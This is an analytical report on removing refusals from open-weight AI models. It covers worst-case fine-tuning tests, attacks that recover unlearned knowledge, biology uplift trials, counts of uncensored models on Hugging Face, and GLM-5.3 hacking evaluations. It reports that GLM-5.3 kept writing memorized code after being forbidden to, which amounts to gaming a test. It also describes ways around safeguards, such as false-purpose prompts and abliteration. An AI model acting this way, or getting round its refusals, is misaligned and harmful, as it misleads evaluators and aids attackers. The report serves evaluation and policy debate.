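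There were no refusals to remove in these tests, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. These results are for an open model from mid-2025, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then.

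### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage otherwise. OpenAI found that the unaltered gpt-oss was below this level in every category it tracks. Its safety advisory group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the maliciously fine-tuned versions were also below it in biology and hacking. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

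The altered gpt-oss may have been only slightly below OpenAI's High level in biology. It did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, described o3 as close to that level. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance, but it would not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders can't check how far below High the altered model was.

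OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. One recommendation was to report refusal rates before and after the training and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its account. METR removed one reference at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions. METR had not been asked to judge whether OpenAI should release the model. The review also did not consider more powerful actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

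Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable, since withholding it does little good if people can download an equivalent. But developers could use this comparison to justify a long series of small increases in risk. Five small advances of 3 points each on a dangerous-capability score, for example, add up to 15 points. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and urged developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. They warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

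The study's "worst case" was only the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and that more pretraining, including on documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have raised the scores. A real attacker has more time than a company preparing a release, and can use techniques invented since the tests.

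### What prompting misses

Evaluators have traditionally looked for dangerous behavior by trying many prompts. They can't try them all, so failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared this approach with changing the model itself. They suggested that evaluators could test a model under more stress than it will meet in use, just as engineers design structures to bear more weight than expected.

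Their main experiment covered 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, each altered by a method meant to make it unlearn hazardous biology. The researchers tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows scores on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and the best version from each of four unlearning methods. Guessing scores about 25%.

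| Version | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering raised the representation rerouting model's score by 40 points, almost to the original level, while the best prompt raised it by only two. An evaluator who used only prompts would therefore have concluded that rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, probably too little to teach the subject from scratch. TAR held up better, but the model's conversation score was 0.12 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the original, and its writing was often not fluent.

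On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions. A company that keeps its model's weights private can also fine-tune the model itself to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract.

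Milder changes, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which versions would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Combining tampering results with prompt results improved the predictions, raising the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

The exceptions show that fine-tuning gives no guaranteed upper limit. All the models in the study were also derived from one fairly small original, and others may behave differently. Che and colleagues ran similar experiments on nine versions of the same model trained to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine versions were too few to establish whether success with one method predicted success with the other.

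### From test scores to practical help

A worst-case test can show that a model will answer and that its answers are correct, but not whether a person could put them into practice. Multiple-choice questions are especially limited, because choosing the right option is easier than planning an experiment or working out why it failed. OpenAI's better tests asked for written answers and troubleshooting, but Wallace and colleagues described most of them as harmless stand-ins for important steps.

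The practical question is how much a model adds to what people can already do, which researchers call uplift. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, defines uplift as the difference between what the model provides and what someone could assemble from public sources, for example with a search engine. By that definition, a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

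Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without AI, which the 2023 pandemic exercise by Gopal and colleagues lacked. Two studies published in February 2026 included one, and their results differed sharply.

Zhang and colleagues studied biology tasks that people can do at a computer. They gave 57 beginners problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the beginners. AI models working alone often did better than the people using them, so participants were not making full use of the models.

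Almost 90% of the study's participants reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, even though the models had safeguards. Removing refusals may therefore make little difference for questions that look like legitimate science. It would matter more for someone whose requests are openly malicious or who doesn't know how to disguise them.

The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Without being taught the techniques, participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

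Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

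Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a small disadvantage and a large benefit, but a fourfold gain like the one at the computer is unlikely for the models of the time. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

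One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that comes from experience and is hard to learn from text. METR (2026) had seen reason to test this directly, because by early 2025 o3 was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use that ability at a lab bench.

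Bad advice also seems to explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a new analysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, examined participants' conversations with the models and their lab notebooks for one of the core tasks. Of the 56 people in the AI group whom the original study had counted as requesting the right materials, many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 56 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that had suggested clumsy technique was the main obstacle.

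Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and answered badly written questions better. The laboratory trial therefore offers little reassurance about current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open models are less than a year behind closed ones. If so, by late 2026 they may well give better advice than the closed models in the trial did. Better advice might not produce more successes, though, and it would take another trial to find out.

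The importance of tacit knowledge is disputed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic lab skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Their roughly 60 years of combined lab experience make their view worth taking seriously, but it is expert judgment rather than a measurement of how often beginners succeed.

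Neither human study isolated the effect of removing refusals. To do that, researchers would have to compare a group using a search engine, a group using an open-weight model that still refuses, and a group using the same model with its refusals removed. The difference between the last two groups would show how much the refusals had limited participants in practice. Such a study would be expensive, and more realistic tasks would make it more dangerous.

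### How rarely developers run these tests

Reports of worst-case testing before release were still rare in 2026. Casper and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in March and as a preprint in August, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing it. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results, but unpublished results can't help others decide whether to use or regulate a model.

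A developer that can afford to train a leading model can afford to remove its refusals and repeat the biology and hacking tests, so cost is a poor reason to skip this basic version of the test. Extra training in dangerous skills is harder, and developers have no agreed standard for how much of it to do.

Results also depend on the tampering method, its settings and the data. A developer could choose a weak attack and report that its model had survived. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a shared set of attacks, defenses and tests. It measures a tampered model's general ability as well as its harmfulness, so evaluators can tell whether an attack has merely damaged the model. Casper and colleagues found that no existing framework covered the full range of possible changes, and that most research still concentrated on fine-tuning. Merging, quantization and other changes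 that people routinely make to open models had received much less testing.

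## 2025 to 2026: altered models become easy to get

Developers rarely publish tests of their models with refusals removed, but anyone can download thousands of such models from Hugging Face. Several researchers and journalists have counted these models since 2025. Their totals seem to conflict, mainly because they counted different things.

### A survey of 8,608 repositories

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for repositories (pages that hold a model's files) whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards. By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 language-model repositories from 1,303 accounts. The roughly nine in ten with download figures had 43.1 million downloads in total. For comparison, Hugging Face hosted more than two million models of all kinds, and one ordinary small model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads.

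The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. The largest account, which appears to belong to one person, held 1,593 repositories and supplied more than a fifth of all downloads. Most of the big suppliers seem to be individuals or small groups who convert models in bulk. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt much of the supply by acting against a few accounts, at least until other people uploaded the same files.

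The most common size among the altered models was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range gaming graphics card. The strongest open-weight models are many times larger, so most of the altered models were probably limited in what they could do, even if they never refused a request.

A label does not prove that a model has lost its refusals, so Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. Each received 50 unsafe requests on subjects such as fraud, election disinformation and evading regulations. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classifications of compliance matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of a sample of 300. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones.

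The difference is large, but it is between two groups of models, not between the same models before and after alteration. One unaltered model complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests tested rules specific to China, such as those on social stability, which even unaltered models often broke. The contrast was clearer for requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts. The unaltered models complied with almost none of these, and the altered models complied with more than 75%.

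Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by family, size and recency, so 80.0% is not an estimate for all 8,608 repositories. The search terms included "roleplay", so some of the repositories may contain storytelling models that nobody had altered to remove refusals.

Lin and colleagues, who traced the ancestry of uncensored models, got a similar result with 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models in their sample answered 69.3% without a stock refusal phrase, while models with safeguards answered 23.1%. The uncensored models' rate was highest for requests about malware (89%) and lowest for adult content (40%).

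### What the counts measure

A count of repositories measures supply rather than use, and it can overstate supply. Someone who alters one model may publish it at several levels of precision, each in its own repository. In Sokhansanj's survey, quantized models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. But the count also omits models that were altered privately and never uploaded.

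Downloads are closer to a measure of use, but Hugging Face does not publish how many different people made them. A researcher who rents a new cloud computer every day might download the same model 365 times in a year, while a company that runs a chatbot for thousands of customers might download it once. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other platforms, and Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on five of those. Neither kind of count shows what people asked the models to do.

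Later counts used narrower categories. NPR reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported more than 6,500 models in July that were tagged as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of a removal tool.

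| Count | Date | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including base models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with keywords that suggest weakened safeguards, including role-play | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |

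NPR's two figures are the only ones here that track a single category over time, and they show a tenfold increase, though some of it may consist of repackaged copies. Comparing the figures without the third column could wrongly suggest that altered models have become scarcer since 2025. Stokel-Walker's July figure includes more kinds of model than NPR's May figure, so the difference between them does not show that people added 500 models in two months.

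Definitions affect download totals even more. The three most downloaded models on Lin and colleagues' list are unaltered releases from the French developer Mistral that the researchers counted as uncensored. Together they had 42.5 million downloads, almost as many as all the models in Sokhansanj's collection combined.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free program for abliterating models, says people have used it to make over 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times. His figures appear in the law firm Akerman's summary of a May 2026 investigation by the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice. Such programs let someone with no expertise abliterate a model in minutes on an ordinary laptop.

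### Documented uses and anecdotes

The best-documented uses are in online services. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found sellers advertising their models' lack of censorship and posting screenshots of malicious code. The uncensored models behind these services included two older ones from OpenAI, which were better at writing malicious code and phishing messages than the open-weight models the study compared them with. OpenAI offered those two only through its own service and withdrew them in January 2024.

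Lin and colleagues found uncensored models in 52 web applications and 229 open-source projects on GitHub, along with 32 listings about such models on three underground forums. Erotic role-play, some of it involving children, was a common use. Other services offered malicious code or help with hacking. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced users taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

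This is good evidence that people build services on uncensored models and that criminals are interested in them. It does not show how many crimes the models contributed to, or whether the criminals could have committed those crimes without them. Some of the services may use unaltered models.

The evidence on extremists is anecdotal. NPR cites a post, found by the nonprofit Counter Extremism Project, in which a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The post does not establish that the person used such a model or got a correct answer. NPR also describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted AI to make scam calls and another recommended Weidmann's program. This shows that criminals know about the program, but not that either user ran it. Several X users said they had made pornography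 with abliterated models, which is easier to believe because people have less reason to invent it.

Accounts of beneficial uses also lack detail. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that models without refusals can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research center supported by the Department of Homeland Security, said that police may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Both uses are plausible, but neither man gave a specific example.

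In a better-documented case from July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the company's requests for help analyzing the logs, so it used an open-weight model from Z.AI instead. Refusals clearly got in the way of legitimate defense, but the open-weight model did the job with its refusals intact. The case therefore supports publishing weights, or giving defenders special access to closed models, more than it supports removing refusals.

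Hunter was most concerned about how some abliterated models encourage users. He described a "bubbly persona" that praises the idea of building a bomb, and he worried about its effect on someone with no other social contact. A model with no information about explosives could still do this kind of harm. Tests of hazardous knowledge would not detect it, and the argument that small altered models are too weak to matter does not address it.

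### Weidmann's case for unrestricted models

Weidmann regards refusal training as censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". He sees a model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and expects criminals to use it as they use other tools. Like Hartford in 2023, he objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

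He also told NPR that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, existing power structures will be locked in "forever". He is working to keep his program available in case the major sites remove altered models.

The search-engine comparison from the 2023 debate is weak for the most capable models, because they can write a new program for a particular target. Calling these models tools does not settle whether they do this well enough to matter, which is a question about capability.

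Weidmann's argument about power is stronger. AI companies already give selected organizations access to models with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and small defenders may not qualify. However, his remedy also gives attackers more power. If an attacker and a hospital with no security staff had equal access to a good hacking model, the attacker might well benefit more. Giving access to more people who can show a legitimate purpose would address part of his complaint, although companies or governments would still decide who qualifies.

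### Where hosting sites draw the line

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves. He told Stokel-Walker that distributing the resulting models to everyone is different, and called the supply on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

The effect of deleting ready-made copies of altered models depends on the model's size. If someone can alter a small model in minutes, deleting the copies delays them by only minutes, though it might still stop people who don't know that programs for altering models exist. The largest models are expensive to run and modify, so a finished copy saves much more work. Hosting sites therefore have more influence over the spread of these more dangerous models.

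Even Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues had judged that abliteration added little risk because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. That was a reasonable comparison of two techniques available to a skilled person, but it barely addressed what would happen once programs automated the work and a public site offered thousands of models already altered.

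Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly prohibit a model merely because someone has removed its refusals. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk of certain misuse, including the production of child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face can delete content or suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions. ConductAtlas notes that the company may also restrict models outside the listed categories case by case, under a clause that sets out no criteria.

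In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an abliterated version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not others. The same uploader still offered another abliterated version, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other accounts continued to advertise models for offensive hacking.

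One removal is not enough to show a policy, but it is consistent with a rule based on a model's advertised purpose. Such a rule is easy to apply and leaves room for legitimate research, but an uploader can evade it by publishing the same weights under a blander name. A rule based on behavior would be harder to evade, but the company would have to test thousands of models and decide how much compliance with harmful requests to allow. That rule would also remove models that security researchers use.

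In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face argued that openness decentralizes power but brings "less risk control", and acknowledged that as a host it may amplify harm. It said it weighs each context separately. In practice, it has applied few warnings. Lin and colleagues found that only 16.5% of the uncensored models they identified were labeled as not for all audiences.

Removing models from one site can also push them to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organized to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Language-model files are often larger, but a popular altered model would probably survive in the same way. Deletion can still reduce casual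 access if the replacement sites are obscure, but Hugging Face is well known.

GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's program, allows code that people could misuse because it considers such code educational and useful to security researchers, according to Akerman. That argument is stronger for the program than for an altered model, because researchers can read the code and learn how it works. But anyone with the hardware can also use the program to replace any model that Hugging Face deletes.

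The debate over open weights can obscure the question of whether sites should host altered copies. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter arguing that open-weight models widen access to AI and let more people find and fix dangerous flaws. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the letter, while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Stokel-Walker reports that Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face, which gives it a more direct interest in the debate. But a site could accept everything in Huang's letter and host every original model, yet still refuse copies whose makers advertise them for attacks.

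### Selling access to a model without refusals

On August 31, 2026, a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and promotes the model for offensive hacking and for testing AI agents. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (Fame Systems, 2026) reports that the startup runs the model itself and sells access over the internet. Customers cannot download the altered weights.

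Legal services of this kind had been rare. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to language models, and found only one uncensored model among 529. The startup was openly selling what criminal services had advertised on underground markets for years.

Customers of a hosted model don't need powerful computers or any knowledge of how to alter a model, so many more people can use the largest models. But hosting also lets the company screen requests and close accounts. The startup told Wright that its models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. Those are few restrictions for a company that sells help with hacking, and customers have to trust it to enforce them.

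The startup seems to be aiming at developers frustrated by other companies' safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Wright considers abandoning safeguards altogether a reckless response. A company could instead check who its customers are and relax refusals only for the work they need to do.

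Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor who hosts a podcast about AI, also criticized the launch, calling it a "nightmare scenario" and predicting a gray market in altered versions of other companies' models. This is plausible because a seller can start with a free model instead of paying to train one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, found it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities with no regulation. Regulating these companies would be easier than stopping the spread of files, because a company has an address and paying customers, but it would not affect anyone running an altered copy at home.

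## Summer and autumn 2026: refusal removal in models with strong hacking skills

Most of the altered models that people download are small, which probably limits the harm they can do. In the summer of 2026, Chinese developers released open-weight models that could carry out much harder hacking tasks. The best documented is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. At least four outside organizations tested it within about ten weeks of its release, and one of them, Anthropic, also removed its refusals.

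### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.AI released the previous version, GLM-5.2, on June 16. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

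GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how testers worded the request. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten tasks that called for an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants. These tasks stated no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Security engineers also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such requests couldn't help them with that work.

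CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place and did not test abliterated copies. It therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The next month Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3. British and American testers tried it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns points for each stage it reaches toward arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

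The same testers also ran the models on a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, an intentional route through it and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

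### The two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. Z.AI warned that the model was now so capable that the company needed two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave access to selected security partners. According to KrASIA, a "trusted access" program initially limited the most sensitive functions to those partners and to verified users.

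Z.AI then published the weights under the MIT license, which permits almost any use, so the access program could no longer keep anyone from using the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. It also suggests that the delay gave both sides of the debate over open weights support for their position, because Z.AI had shown some caution but had also conceded that the model was dangerous enough to need it.

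A delay can give partners time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Two weeks is short for this, because a fix protects users only after they install it. The developer can also use the time to improve the model's refusals, but the improvement lasts only until someone removes them, and altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days. Z.AI very likely expected this, because the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which it helped write earlier in the year, anticipates it.

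### Anthropic's study

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). The tests compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and released only to selected defenders because it was so good at building exploits.

The technology blogger Vonk (2026) reports the study's main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 100 harder tasks that used open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on these tasks, and Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

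ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, so a model's training data may have described them. Anthropic also had a researcher use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. One browser is a small sample, but this result is harder to explain by memorization. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

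GLM-5.3 refuses when someone asks it outright to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple ways around this in a simulated setting, 50 times each. Giving the model a false explanation of the purpose worked 64% of the time. A technique that requires more control over the model's output than Anthropic allows its customers worked 92% of the time, and abliteration worked every time.

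Anthropic did the abliteration itself. According to Vonk, the unaltered model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused between 2 and 12%. Its scores on science questions did not fall. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and cost more to alter than the 70-billion-parameter model for which Arditi and colleagues had put the cost at under $5 in 2024. The sum is still small for a criminal group, and people who download a finished copy pay none of it. They need data-center hardware to run the model, but they can rent it.

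The science scores are only indirect evidence that the edit left the hacking skill intact. But they are consistent with the earlier tests of smaller models, in which abliteration barely changed scores on knowledge and math.

Fasano and colleagues add that the same three attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic could try only one of them, the false explanation, on Claude as a customer would. The other two need access that customers don't have, because Anthropic keeps the weights and controls how people use them. The comparison is good evidence for the value of that control, but it does not show that Claude's own refusal training would hold up any better if its weights leaked.

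### One model, several scores

CAISI had published its assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days before Anthropic published its own. CAISI called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best US models. Two more sets of results followed in October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks with many dependent stages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), gives the results from Japan's AI Safety Institute, which ran ExploitBench again.

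| Tester | Test | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | Complete exploits, as a share of attempts | 12.2% | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | Partial credit, best of three attempts | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| Japan's institute | ExploitBench | Partial credit, normally one attempt | 52.1% | 32.6% (Opus 4.8) |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks | Scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |

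The first two rows look like a contradiction, but they mostly reflect different scoring. Suppose a model has a chance *p* of building a complete exploit on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)³.

With *p* at 12.2%, this comes to about 32%. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the easier flaws and never on the hardest. Partial credit raises the score much further, since an exploit that gets halfway earns about half the points from CAISI and none from Anthropic. In the Japanese results, for example, GLM-5.3 earned 52.1% of the available points in a run where it reached arbitrary code execution on only 7 of the 41 flaws (17%).

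Anthropic and CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which it had announced a little over four months before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. CAISI used the best US models it had tested by September, and US models had improved by then. If GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview, it is therefore roughly four months behind US models. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, CAISI found a wider gap, with GLM-5.3 at 9.4% and the best US model at 44.4%.

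Vonk points out that both organizations tested the US models with safeguards switched off. For its July report, CAISI explained that it turned off outer safeguards such as classifiers but left the trained refusals in place. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but the public can't get those versions of the US models. An attacker without special access has to choose between GLM-5.3, with or without its refusals, and a US model with its filters on. For that attacker, GLM-5.3 may well be the better hacking tool despite the four-month gap.

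Japan's institute nearly missed GLM-5.3's ability. In its first run the model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the records, GLM-5.3 had never submitted any code for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute corrected the software that connected the model to the test, GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only slightly, to 3.37. Earlier in October the institute had reported, based on GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced exploit building to open-weight models was still limited, but that finding was out of date four weeks later.

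A fault of this kind distorts a test result in the same way as a refusal, because the model scores zero on work it can do. The institute warned against concluding that an open-weight model lacks a capability just because it did not show up in one test, 日本時事新聞 reports. Attackers can change the model's tools and the information it is given as often as they like, and at Z.AI's prices the institute's final run would have cost only about $17 a task.

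Some of the scores may be too high. The institute tested V8 without the protections that a real browser puts around it, so a success on ExploitBench would not be enough to take over someone's computer. Scores may also be too high when a model has memorized the code it is tested on. In a separate test by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing the planted flaw with the remembered original would not work on unfamiliar software. In further tests, Irregular forbade GLM-5.3 to write out memorized code, but the model repeatedly did so anyway.

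Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so memorization probably affects the absolute scores more than the ranking. It is also less obviously a problem in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, recover from mistakes and coordinate several machines. GLM-5.3 completed three of them, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

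### How much the refusals were holding back

Irregular used Z.AI's official release of GLM-5.3, which refused none of the 13 attack tasks. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had also complied with requests to build exploits. There were hardly any refusals to remove for this kind of work, so a person who can describe a hacking job in neutral terms gains little from an abliterated copy.

The refusals that do exist would also do little to stop a patient user. The false explanation that Anthropic tried worked 64% of the time. If tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is 95% (1 − 0.36³). A model might keep refusing the same request, which would lower that figure, but the user could also reword the request.

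As with biology questions, removing refusals probably matters most for people who openly state a criminal purpose. It may also matter in long, unsupervised attacks. An unaltered model might carry out the first steps but stop when it finds signs that it has broken into a hospital's network, while an abliterated model would be less likely to stop. None of the published tests of GLM-5.3 measured this. It would be worth measuring, because removing refusals might help a skilled attacker most in these attacks.

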